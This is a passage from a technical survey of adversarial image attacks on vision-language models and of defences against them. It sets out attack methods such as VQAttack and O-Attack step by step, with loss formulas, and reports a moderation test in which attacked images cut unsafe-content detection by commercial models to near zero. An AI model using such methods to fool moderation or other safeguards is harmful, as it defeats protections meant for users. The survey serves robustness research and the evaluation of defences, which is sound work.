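| BLIP | 25.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| UniTAB | 48.4 | 14.2 | 62.2 |
| OFA | 54.1 | 10.2 | 78.8 |

Part of the full method's advantage comes from having several tries, since it succeeds if any of them works. On ViLT and UniTAB, its success rate is no higher than the sum of the two single attacks' rates. It is far above that sum only on OFA, which suggests that altering the image and question together helped there.

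These rates count any change of answer, even though the new answer can also be right. Yin and colleagues therefore had three people judge the answers to 650 random examples from ViLT against the original image and question. The majority judged 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong, while the automatic measure had put the success rate at 78%. For SSP, the strongest competing image attack on this model, the human judgment was 28% and the automatic measure 50%. The automatic measure ranked the two attacks correctly but overstated how often they succeeded, by a similar factor for each. Xu and colleagues had avoided untargeted attacks partly because a changed answer can still be right.

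Noise computed on a model doesn't always transfer to a fine-tuned version of that model either. In a classification test, the researchers fine-tuned two of CLIP's image encoders, a ResNet and a transformer, to read house numbers and attacked them with noise computed on the originals. The noise fooled the fine-tuned ResNet on 85.0% of the images and the fine-tuned transformer on only 15.7%.

### VQAttack, step by step

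In *VQAttack*, Yin and colleagues removed the need to query the victim and allowed it to be a different model altogether. The attacker knows the correct answers but has only a pre-trained surrogate. After adding a little random noise to the image, the method runs 20 rounds with a budget of 16/255:

1. It takes a sign-gradient step that lowers the similarity between original and altered features, in all layers of the image encoder and of the encoder that combines image and text.
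2. It takes another sign-gradient step that makes the correct answer harder to recover.
3. In some rounds, it takes a further image step that also counts the text features, then replaces words in the question.

The answer-based step relies on a side effect of pre-training. Many of these models learned to fill in words hidden from a caption, so they can score words even though they cannot yet answer questions. ChatGPT merges the question and the correct answer into one statement. "What room is this?" and "kitchen" might become "This room is a kitchen". The attack hides the word "kitchen" and lowers the probability that the surrogate restores it from the picture and the rest of the sentence:

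$$L_a = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log p\big(y_{ij} \mid s_i,\, x'\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the statement for the $i$-th correct answer with the answer hidden, and $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th hidden word. This expression is the negative of the summed cross-entropy of the correct answers. VQAttack thus gets an answer loss like the 2018 attack's from a model with no answer layer, but it only pushes the model away from the correct answers, not towards a chosen one.

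The method rarely tries to change words because questions are short, averaging 6.2 words in VQA v2. For a question with three informative words, it tries every fifth round. It uses the gradient to estimate where each word's vector should move, picks the likely substitute nearest to that point, and keeps it only if the similarity between the new and original questions stays above 0.95.

Anyone who reimplements VQAttack should check the sign of the image update. In the paper's text, the attack minimises both image losses, but the pseudocode adds the sign of the gradient to the image, which would raise the losses and help the model answer correctly. The success rates make it almost certain that the experiments used the right direction.

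The next table shows success rates in percent on 6,000 VQA v2 questions that every victim had answered correctly. In the bold diagonal entries, the victim is a fine-tuned version of the surrogate.

| Surrogate | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMO-B | VLMO-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | **79.0** | 30.4 | 28.0 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| ALBEF | 21.6 | **75.2** | 61.3 | 42.3 | 26.0 |
| TCL | 21.8 | 58.4 | **76.5** | 47.5 | 30.5 |
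| VLMO-B | 18.7 | 48.1 | 43.6 | **75.0** | 30.8 |
| VLMO-L | 13.1 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 33.8 | **61.6** |

When the surrogate and victim models share their pre-trained structure, the attack succeeds on 62% to 79% of the questions. When the models differ, the average for each surrogate is between 22% and 34%, but these averages also include TextVQA, where transfer was weaker. One of the two identical entries for VLMO-L may be a copying error, because the published rows also match for five of the six competing methods.

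ALBEF and TCL have the same layers but different pre-training tasks, and attack images transfer between them about 60% of the time. ViLT has a single linear layer to prepare the patches instead of a deep image encoder, and images from the other models fool it on 13% to 22% of the questions. Both results fit the ResNet-152 explanation. However, VLMO-B and VLMO-L also share a design and differ mainly in size (175 million and 562 million parameters), and transfer between them is only 31% to 34%. Images made on VLMO-B fooled ALBEF and TCL more often than they fooled VLMO-L, so similarity of design is at best a rough guide to transfer.

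Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, on the grounds that images made on VLMO-L fooled other models less often than images made on VLMO-B. That shows how well a model's images transfer, but is weak evidence of how well the model itself resists attack. Their attacks on the two models are better evidence, because images made on TCL or ALBEF fooled VLMO-L less often than VLMO-B, although images made on ViLT did not.

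VQAttack also rewords the question, so none of these success rates measure the effect of image noise alone. The strongest image-only attack in the comparison was again SSP, which reached 38.3% when transferred from TCL to ALBEF, against 58.4% for VQAttack. Attacks that changed only the words mostly stayed below 13% across different models. The scoring is stricter than in *VLATTACK*, because an answer counts as wrong only if it matches none of the accepted answers. It can still mark a valid synonym as an error, or an answer that is right for the reworded question.

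The hidden-answer step usually helped, but it slightly lowered success in one combination of VLMO-B and ViLT on TextVQA. The paper attributes this to the different ways the two models learned to fill in words. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report more broadly that adding more elaborate losses to attacks on pre-trained models raised success on the surrogate but hardly improved transfer. They see this as overfitting, since optimizing an image for a complicated objective can exploit quirks that only the surrogate has.

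Their own method skips the usual final round of word changes and drops words that have little to do with the picture before computing the noise. For example, if a sentence mentions a dog's owner but no owner is visible, the word "owner" gives the attack no useful direction. On a caption-matching task, the simpler method improved transfer by 8.0% to 14.7% over the best earlier attack and took about a third of the time. Caption matching depends directly on the similarity that these attacks reduce, so the gains may be smaller for question answering.

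### Steering a hidden model towards a chosen scene

VQAttack makes a hidden model err but doesn't choose the error. AttackVLM, a 2023 method, set out to make hidden VLMs describe something the attacker had picked. *SGHA-Attack* explains its two versions, both of which rely on a surrogate such as CLIP that places images and texts in one shared space. The first moves the altered image towards a target sentence by minimising

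$$1 - \cos\big(\phi(x'),\, \psi(T)\big)$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders and $T$ is the sentence. The other moves it towards a picture of what the sentence describes. A VLM that receives the altered image should then describe it in terms close to the target, although the attacker can't dictate the words.

A single target picture shows only one version of the scene, and matching it closely on one surrogate may not transfer to other models. SGHA-Attack therefore generates many pictures from the target sentence, keeps those closest to the sentence according to the surrogate, and steers the attacked image towards a weighted mixture of them. It also matches features in intermediate layers, whereas AttackVLM matched only the final output.

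Other methods from 2025 and 2026 use several surrogates and random crops. Noise that has to work on every surrogate at once is less able to exploit the quirks of any one of them. M-Attack, the method Li and colleagues used in their comparison of optimisers, crops and enlarges a random part of the altered image at each step and matches that part to the target. The noise then has to carry the target's content in many regions and at many scales, so it depends less on how one encoder divides the picture into patches.

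Several later attacks build on this. FOA-Attack also matches the features of individual patches, M-Attack-V2 averages over many crops at each step, and MPCAttack adds surrogates trained differently from CLIP. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, O-Attack, on 24 models.

O-Attack is based on a comparison of how CLIP surrogates and two open VLMs arrange the same 1,000 images in their feature spaces. Some pairs of layers shortly before the end were more alike than the final layers, so O-Attack matches a block of late layers instead of only the last one. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step so that the noise can't depend on any single part.

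Its objective favours noise that works evenly across surrogates, by maximising the average similarity to the target across surrogates and crops minus a penalty for the variance. Suppose one noise pattern scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates and another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.67, but its variance is 0.08 and the other's is about 0.002. With equal weight on average and variance, the totals are 0.62 and 0.66, so the second pattern wins. A hidden model is in effect one more surrogate whose score the attacker can't see, so it makes sense to avoid noise that works very well on two models and fails on a third.

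### Results on recent models

The main test paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 random target images. Each model described the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. The comparison also included two older approaches, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack. Chain of Attack refines AttackVLM's matching of images and texts and uses one surrogate. AnyAttack trains a network to generate the noise.

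The table shows the average success rate on ten commercial models at a budget of 16/255 and on six of those models at 8/255. It also shows the six models' accuracy on VQA v2 after an attack at 16/255. Their accuracy without an attack was 60.7%.

| Attack | Surrogates | Captions, 16/255 | Captions, 8/255 | VQA accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 1 | 0.6% | – | – |
| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.1% | – | – |
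| M-Attack | 3 | 36.2% | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 44.0% | 14.7% | 29.5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 65.5% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 64.6% | 34.3% | 22.0% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.1% | 47.7% | 16.1% |

The number of surrogates clearly doesn't determine success by itself. O-Attack with three surrogates beat MPCAttack with five, and adding a fourth raised O-Attack's average on the six models only from 81.4% to 82.2%. With fewer than three, its average fell to between 60.0% and 74.9%. In a version without the random switching-off, matching late image layers instead of the last one raised success from 60.7% to 71.2%. Using three crops per step instead of ten lowered O-Attack's average from 81.4% to 71.7%, but cut the time per image from about 245 seconds to 86.

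The noise budget matters more here than in white-box attacks. Schlarmann and Hein's white-box attack made nearly all of OpenFlamingo's correct answers wrong with a budget of 1/255, while O-Attack failed on more than half of the images at 8/255. The percentages at the smaller budget are whole numbers for every model, which suggests this test used only 100 images.

M-Attack's results leave it unclear whether newer models resist transfer better. Li and colleagues reported 95% success on GPT-4o for one version of the attack, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4. On Anthropic's models, success rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The two studies may have used different thresholds for success, so only a test of old and new models under the same rules could settle this.

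The next table lists the six models that have O-Attack results on both tasks. The VQA test used some of the original questions and 300 images from VQA v2, each altered towards a random target image.

| Model | Captions, success | VQA accuracy, no attack | VQA accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81.6% | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 22.3% |
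| Grok 4.3 (4.1 for VQA) | 85.7% | 45.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% | 78.8% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 57.5% | 10.3% |

Judging by the paper's references, the Claude and Gemini models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not the largest of their families. On the 14 other models in the study, O-Attack succeeded on 81.7% of the images on average, ranging from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6. Earlier LLaVA models take their image features from CLIP, the family of all three surrogates, so related encoders may explain the high rate on LLaVA-1.6, as ResNet-152 did for MCB and N2NMN. The makers of closed models rarely say what their vision encoders derive from, so high transfer to such a model could mean that very different systems share a weakness, or only that the encoders are related.

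### What the success rates measure

A caption rating above 0.5 is a loose standard. One target image showed boats in a marina, and Seed 2.0 described the altered image as a "distorted, glitched image" of canal boats. That description has the right subject but would alert a careful user that something was wrong. Another model described a street scene. O-Attack's average rating on the ten commercial models was 0.648, not far above the threshold, so a stricter threshold could lower the success rate considerably.

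Chance agreement, however, is a minor problem here. Chain of Attack succeeded on only 0.6% of the images under the same rules, so the rating model seldom mistakes an unrelated description for a match.

The VQA results measure how many correct answers the model loses. M-Attack's caption rate on the six models was less than half of O-Attack's (39.7% against 81.4%), but it still removed 52% of the correct answers, compared with O-Attack's 73%. FOA-Attack did better than M-Attack on captions but no better on questions. An image can evidently stop a model from answering correctly without making it describe the target scene, so caption similarity is a poor substitute for testing the model on questions.

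The accuracies before the attack also look low. GPT-5.4 scored 69.6%, lower than the much older and smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored on VQA v2 in other studies. Claude 4.6 scored 45.2%, lower than the 50.39% that a 2015 model reached on the original dataset without seeing the image. These models probably worded many correct answers differently from the annotators. Some of the answers marked wrong after the attack may also have changed only in wording, but the average fall of 45 points is too large for that to be the main cause.

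Nie and colleagues didn't check whether the answers fitted the target image. If the target shows a kitchen and the question is "What room is this?", the answer "kitchen" would show that the attack can steer the model, while "bathroom" would show only that it can disrupt the model. The VQA scores don't distinguish between these outcomes, so they measure untargeted success even though the attack was targeted. They aren't comparable with the 79 and 60 transfers of 2018, where the hidden model had to give one chosen answer.

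The paper's content moderation test comes closer to making a model give an answer the attacker chose. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether pictures contained unsafe material, such as violence. O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the attacker always wanted the same answer, "safe", and any harmless target scene would lead to it.

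### What remains of the 2018 recipe

The cross-entropy of a chosen answer, the core of the 2018 loss, has no place in O-Attack or its competitors, because the surrogates don't answer questions. Its partner, the term that pushes down the model's current answer, has survived in another form. O-Attack scores each altered image by

$$\cos\big(\phi(x'),\, \psi(T_{target})\big) - \cos\big(\phi(x'),\, \psi(T_{source})\big)$$

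where $T_{target}$ describes the target image and $T_{source}$ the original one. This is the counterpart of the target's logit minus the rival's, with captions in place of answers. The rival is fixed here, whereas the 2018 attack looked it up again at every step. Removing all text guidance from O-Attack lowered its success on the six models from 81.4% to 64.2%, so the text is worth keeping even when the attack also has a target image.

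O-Attack also uses Adam, as the 2018 attack did, and clips the noise to its budget after each step. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used the 2018 method as a baseline and found Adam much weaker than sign-gradient steps. On visual entailment with ALBEF, it succeeded 58.2% of the time, against 77.3% for PGD with the same loss. But every attack in that comparison ran for 10 steps, while the 2018 attack makes at least 50. The gap therefore probably comes from the settings rather than the optimiser, as O-Attack's results with 300 Adam steps also suggest.

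O-Attack cannot use the 2018 attack's stopping rule, which depends on reading the victim's answer. Instead, it runs for a fixed number of steps, and only afterwards is the image tested on the victim. It also replaces the RMSE penalty with an l-infinity limit, but the amount of noise has barely changed. At a limit of 16/255, O-Attack's normalised Euclidean distance is 0.0427, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 11 grey levels, compared with an average of just under 10 for the white-box images of 2018.

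## Defences tested on question answering

Xu and colleagues attacked models that had no defence, and most later researchers did the same. Others have tried to protect the models by smoothing the attention map, training on altered inputs, replacing the vision encoder or asking the question in several ways. Their results are hard to compare because they tested against attacks of very different strengths.

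### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An attack on a defended model can fail because the defence removed the harmful images within the noise budget, or because it only hid the gradient that leads to them, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a system might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before the model receives the image. Tiny changes to a pixel then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot start. The harmful images still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients and applying it only when checking the answer.

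An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence includes a random step, the gradient changes from run to run, so testers usually average it over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

It is a warning sign of gradient masking if transferred images do more harm than white-box ones, or if accuracy hardly falls when the noise budget grows fourfold. A white-box attacker can always copy a black-box attacker or use less than the full budget, so in either case the white-box attack has probably missed more damaging noise. Running the attack on the undefended model is another useful check, because an attack that leaves that model with much of its accuracy is too weak to reveal much about the defended one.

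### Smoothing the attention map

In *Induced Attention Invariance* (2019), Sharma and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for attention maps that react strongly to the pixels:

$$L_{robust} = L + \lambda\, E_I\left[E_A\left[\left\lVert \frac{\partial A}{\partial I} \right\rVert^2\right]\right]$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $I$ the image and $A$ the attention scores. The penalty is the squared gradient of the scores, averaged over the map and the training images. It uses the scores before the softmax, because the softmax makes each weight depend on all the others.

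The table shows accuracy in percent on VQA v2. The last column shows what Sharma and colleagues call the attack success rate, which is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, averaged over the three attacks.

| Model | Penalty | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Momentum FGSM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | No | 60.1 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
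| | Yes | 59.3 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 12.1 |
| Attention on Attention | No | 64.5 | 50.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 24.9 |
| | Yes | 63.8 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 11.8 |
| Bilinear Attention Network | No | 70.1 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 18.2 |
| | Yes | 69.5 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 8.4 |

The penalty more than halved the attack success rate on every model and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The attention maps also changed less under attack and kept more of their sharpness.

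The attacks were weak, though. Iterative FGSM reduced the accuracy of the undefended Show, Ask, Attend and Answer model by only a third. The model's three scores are within half a point of those for the poorly tuned baselines in *Attend and Attack*, which suggests that the attacks used the same settings. Sharma and colleagues do not report the noise budget or the number of steps.

None of the attacks took the penalty into account either. The penalty limits the slope of the attention scores at the training images, but the slope may be steeper a short distance away. Suppose noise of size $\delta$ in some direction raises a region's score by $0.1\delta + 0.05\delta^2$. The slope at the original image is 0.1, so a linear estimate of the rise for noise of size 8 is 0.8. The actual rise is 4.0, which multiplies the region's weight relative to the others by about 55.

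Flattening the gradient at the original image is also a direct way to mask it. The iterative attacks did more harm than the single-step one, so one warning sign of masking is absent. A proper test would start from random noise, take many steps and also attack the image features, which the penalty does not protect.

### Training on altered features

Adversarial training is a more direct defence that generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a VQA model called BUTD (bottom-up and top-down attention), mainly to raise accuracy on ordinary data. BUTD receives up to 100 image regions, each described by 2,048 numbers from an object detector. The method adds noise to these numbers, not to the pixels.

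The method alters the features of each training example with two steps of iterative FGSM. The features range from 0 to 83, and each step moves them by 0.0625. Two steps can therefore move a value by at most 0.125, so the stated limit of 0.3 never applies. The method also rewords each question by translating it into French and Portuguese and back. It uses the altered examples only from epoch 10 to epoch 15 of 25, because using them until the end gave lower clean accuracy.

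| Attack at test time | BUTD | BUTD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.32% | 65.16% |
| Iterative FGSM, two steps, as in training | 30.83% | 44.57% |
| Reworded question | 54.03% | 63.18% |
| Both | 22.09% | 43.64% |
| PGD, six steps, limit 0.5 | 18.05% | 22.64% |

Unlike most defences, this one raised clean accuracy. Training on random noise did not raise it (63.28%), so the gain depended on the direction of the noise.

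The protection against feature noise is much less certain. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.7 points to 4.6 when the attack took six larger steps instead of two small ones. Six steps are still few, and a longer attack might remove most of the remaining lead.

Tang and colleagues also attacked the features directly, which an attacker with only an image file cannot do. Pixel noise does not let an attacker set each feature separately, but it may move some features by far more than 0.5, and it can change which regions the detector proposes. The results therefore don't establish how well the model would withstand an altered image.

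### Robust vision encoders

Many VLMs take their image features from CLIP, so a more robust CLIP encoder could protect all of them. The two standard methods, TeCoA and FARE, train the encoder $\phi$ further by solving

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\lVert z - x_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\phi, z)$$

For each training image $x_i$, PGD searches within the budget $\varepsilon$ for the altered image $z$ with the highest loss. The training step then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower that loss.

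In TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, $L$ is the cross-entropy of the image's correct class in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The logits are the cosine similarities between the image features and short texts such as "A photo of" followed by a class name. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed FARE, which needs no labels:

$$L_{FARE} = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

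Here $\phi_0$ is the original CLIP encoder. FARE trains the encoder so that even the worst noise from an untargeted encoder attack moves the features only a little. The search for the worst noise includes the unaltered image, so the clean features also stay close to CLIP's. The new encoder can therefore replace CLIP in an existing VLM without retraining the other parts.

TeCoA does not try to preserve CLIP's original features. It fits the features to the ImageNet class names using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, although the rest of the VLM depends on that length. FARE's training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

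The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent with each encoder.

| Encoder | Training budget | VQA v2, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | TextVQA, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
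| FARE | 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |

On VQA v2 the two methods are about equally robust, and FARE's advantage is its higher accuracy on clean images. Both are far better than no defence, but the attack at 4/255 still removed more than half of the correct answers. The 30.5% accuracy is also well below the 50.39% that the model of Agrawal and colleagues reached without any image. The comparison is rough because answers in that older dataset were easier to guess, but it suggests that the noise still steers the defended model towards wrong answers rather than merely hiding the picture.

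These figures deserve more trust than the earlier ones because the attack was thorough. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each of the five most common human answers, setting a question aside once its score reached zero. They attacked the remaining questions again at higher numerical precision, then tried to force the replies "Maybe" and "Word". On OpenFlamingo with the 4/255 FARE encoder, replacing an earlier single attack with this sequence lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 38.0% to 26.3% at a budget of 2/255 and cut the running time from about five hours to 40 minutes.

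A robust encoder differs from a standard one only in its weights and adds no random or rounding step, so the attacker can follow the gradient through the whole defended model. A strong standard attack is therefore already close to an adaptive one. The usual signs of gradient masking are also absent, since accuracy falls as the noise budget grows and, in a captioning test, attack images made on undefended models did little harm.

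Schlarmann and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, but only on captioning. With the original CLIP encoder, attacks at 2/255 produced the exact target sentence every time with 10,000 steps, but only 59.3% of the time with 500. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the 10,000-step attack never succeeded, even at 4/255. This is strong evidence of robustness for the six long target sentences tested. Forcing a single word such as "red" is probably much easier, since noise within the same limit already changes many answers.

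The FARE and TeCoA encoders protect only the image input. Ren and colleagues created attacks that changed both a word and the pixels, then transferred them to CLIP models with these encoders. In a caption-matching test, the models failed on 52.2% of images with FARE and 64.6% with TeCoA, though these rates appear to include mistakes the models make without an attack.

### Larger robust encoders

FARE's compatibility with CLIP also limits it, because the encoder has to stay close to features that were not designed to be robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan dropped this constraint by building LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start, some on very large collections of web images and captions. The table gives accuracy in percent on VQA v2. The ensemble attack is similar to the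 attack sequence in *Robust CLIP*.

| Encoder | No attack | Auto-PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 67.1 | 40.9 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 57.9 | 38.6 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| AdvXL-G, web captions, then ImageNet | 67.5 | 51.0 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web captions only | 72.4 | 57.8 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

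AdvXLCLIP-L kept nearly twice as much accuracy as FARE under the ensemble and lost only three points without an attack. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces, so size does not explain the gain. Its training data probably does, but the scale of that data and its use of captions changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. The ViT-B/16 encoder was trained without large-scale data or captions, but it is also a smaller network, so comparing it with AdvXLCLIP-L does not isolate the effect of the data.

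Under a single Auto-PGD attack at 8/255, undefended CLIP scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained ViT-B/16. Under the ensemble of attacks, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0%, while ViT-B/16's was 13.2%.

Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the rest of the VLM. When they started from ordinary CLIP, average accuracy on four VQA datasets fell from 54.5% to 36.5% without an attack and stayed at zero under the ensemble. When they started from AdvXLCLIP-L, the training raised average accuracy under the ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports similar gains from the same kind of training, with 1.4% on VQA v2 at 4/255 and 11.3% at 8/255. This second stage of training seems to matter most against strong attacks.

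Adding a second encoder can raise clean accuracy, but it weakens the defence. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), adding ordinary CLIP beside a robust encoder raised clean accuracy on VQA v2 from 68.0% to 76.3%, but lowered accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 52.1% to 32.6%. Adding FARE instead gave 42.8% under attack, almost the same as FARE alone. The attacker only has to corrupt the weaker encoder's features, and the language model does not learn to ignore them.

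Other defences stay closer to the original method, with smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average VQA accuracy at 8/255 that is 0.6% above TeCoA and 1.4% above FARE. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE encoders, because FARE tends to keep more accuracy on clean images while TeCoA is more robust to noise above the training budget. On image classification, the accuracy of a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 fell from 44.6% at that budget to 18.6% at 4/255. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the responses of CLIP's text encoder to adjust the limit on feature drift for each image.

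### Changing the question or the image at test time

Retraining an encoder requires access to its weights. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, proposed a defence that needs only the model's answers. PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A language model rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions. For a traffic light, these might ask whether a light is visible, which lamp is lit and what color that lamp is.
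3. The VLM answers all 15 questions about the image.
4. The language model combines the three answers for each version into one, and a majority vote over the five versions decides the final answer.

PDA relies on the tendency of noise computed for one question to fail on another. Without an attack, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQA v2 only slightly, from 86.2% to 87.1%. The table shows accuracy under attack.

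| Attack | No defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 45% | 75% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 42% | 74% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 39% | 72% |
| EOT over paraphrases | 41% | 72% |
| EOT over decompositions | 40% | 70% |
| EOT over both | 42% | 74% |
| Transfer from another encoder | 77% | 81% |
| AttackVLM | 75% | 79% |
| AnyAttack | 79% | 81% |

In the same study, accuracy at 2/255 was 75% with PDA, 70% with FARE and 69% with TeCoA. But PGD at that budget left undefended LLaVA with 45%, while the attack in *Robust CLIP* left it with 2.9%. At 8/255 the figures were 39% and zero. The study's clean accuracy for LLaVA, 86.2%, is more than ten points above other measurements on this dataset, so the questions or the scoring must differ. Even so, a competent white-box attack at 8/255 should leave very little accuracy. In another test in the paper, Ovis2 kept 88.0% under attack with no defence.

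Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows for either PDA or the undefended model, so the attack is probably weak. If only PDA showed this pattern, it would normally suggest gradient masking.

Xu, Luo and Liu tried to adapt the attack to the defence with EOT attacks, which raise the average loss over sampled paraphrases, sampled decompositions or both. The undefended model answers only the original question, yet all three EOT attacks harmed it more than PGD aimed at that question. PGD must therefore have stopped well short of the best noise. EOT over both paraphrases and decompositions did less harm to PDA than EOT over either one, even though it models the defence more completely. Too few samples or steps could explain this.

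The attack also probably targeted only the VLM's answers to the separate questions, leaving out the step that combines them and the vote. The formula includes the complete defence in the loss, but the helper model in the main tests was GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights are private, so no gradient can pass through the combining step.

Attacks that don't depend on the question are the more serious threat. CroPA made OpenFlamingo give one chosen reply to almost any question, and noise aimed at the vision encoder damages the evidence for all 15 questions at once. The last two rows of the table give some support for this, because AttackVLM and AnyAttack both work on image features. If the victim was the same 7B model, PDA recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to PGD at 2/255 but only about a third of that lost to these two attacks. The losses were small, so this evidence is weak. A white-box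 attack on LLaVA's own encoder would be a much better test.

The full version of PDA needs 15 calls to the VLM per question and, by the paper's formula, about 22 to the helper model. On an image classification task it took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5. The fastest variant, which only paraphrases and votes, took 5.5 seconds and raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 47.2% to 58.4%. PDA also needs a capable helper. With Llama-3.1-8B as the helper, the defence lowered Ovis2's accuracy under attack from 88.0% to 61.2%, a much larger drop than the noise had caused.

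Compressing the image as a JPEG raised LLaVA's accuracy under PGD from 45% to 68%, and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. These steps take little compute and achieve most of what PDA does. Combining PDA with random changes raised accuracy to 80%. But the PGD noise was not optimized to withstand compression or random changes.

Malik and colleagues tested a similar defence more strictly. They added random noise to the image before LLaVA received it, which raised accuracy under the ensemble attack from near zero to about that of the robust encoders. The noise moved the features of attacked images closer to those of the originals, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence withstood an attacker who used EOT over the noise, but not a fully white-box adaptive attacker. Surviving EOT is therefore weak evidence that a random defence is safe, and EOT is the strongest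 test that PDA has faced. Malik and colleagues also found that warning the model about possible tampering, or adding random text to the prompt, helped undefended models only marginally under the ensemble attack.

### How far the evidence goes

The next table sorts the defences by the share of its clean VQA v2 accuracy that the undefended model kept under the same attack. A low share means a demanding test. The undefended model in the attention penalty row is Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

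| Defence | Attack | Undefended model kept | Defended model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty | Iterative FGSM, budget not stated | 67% | 86% |
| PDA | EOT over decompositions | 46% | 80% |
| Training on altered features | PGD on features, six steps | 29% | 35% |
| FARE | Auto-PGD ensemble, 4/255 | 0% | 45% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Auto-PGD ensemble, 8/255 | 0% | 52% |

The two highest figures for defended models were measured under the two weakest attacks, so they are no reason to prefer those defences. Only the robust encoders have been tested against an attack that reduces an ordinary model's accuracy to zero, and AdvXLCLIP-L kept more of its accuracy than FARE at twice the noise. A stronger attack could still lower both encoders' figures.

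All of these tests count the correct answers a model loses under attack. None measures how often an attacker can make a defended model give one chosen short answer. Forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing just any error, so the robust encoders may protect better against the 2018 attack than their accuracy suggests. Running the 2018 loss against a LLaVA model with one of these encoders, using plausible answers as targets, would show whether they do.
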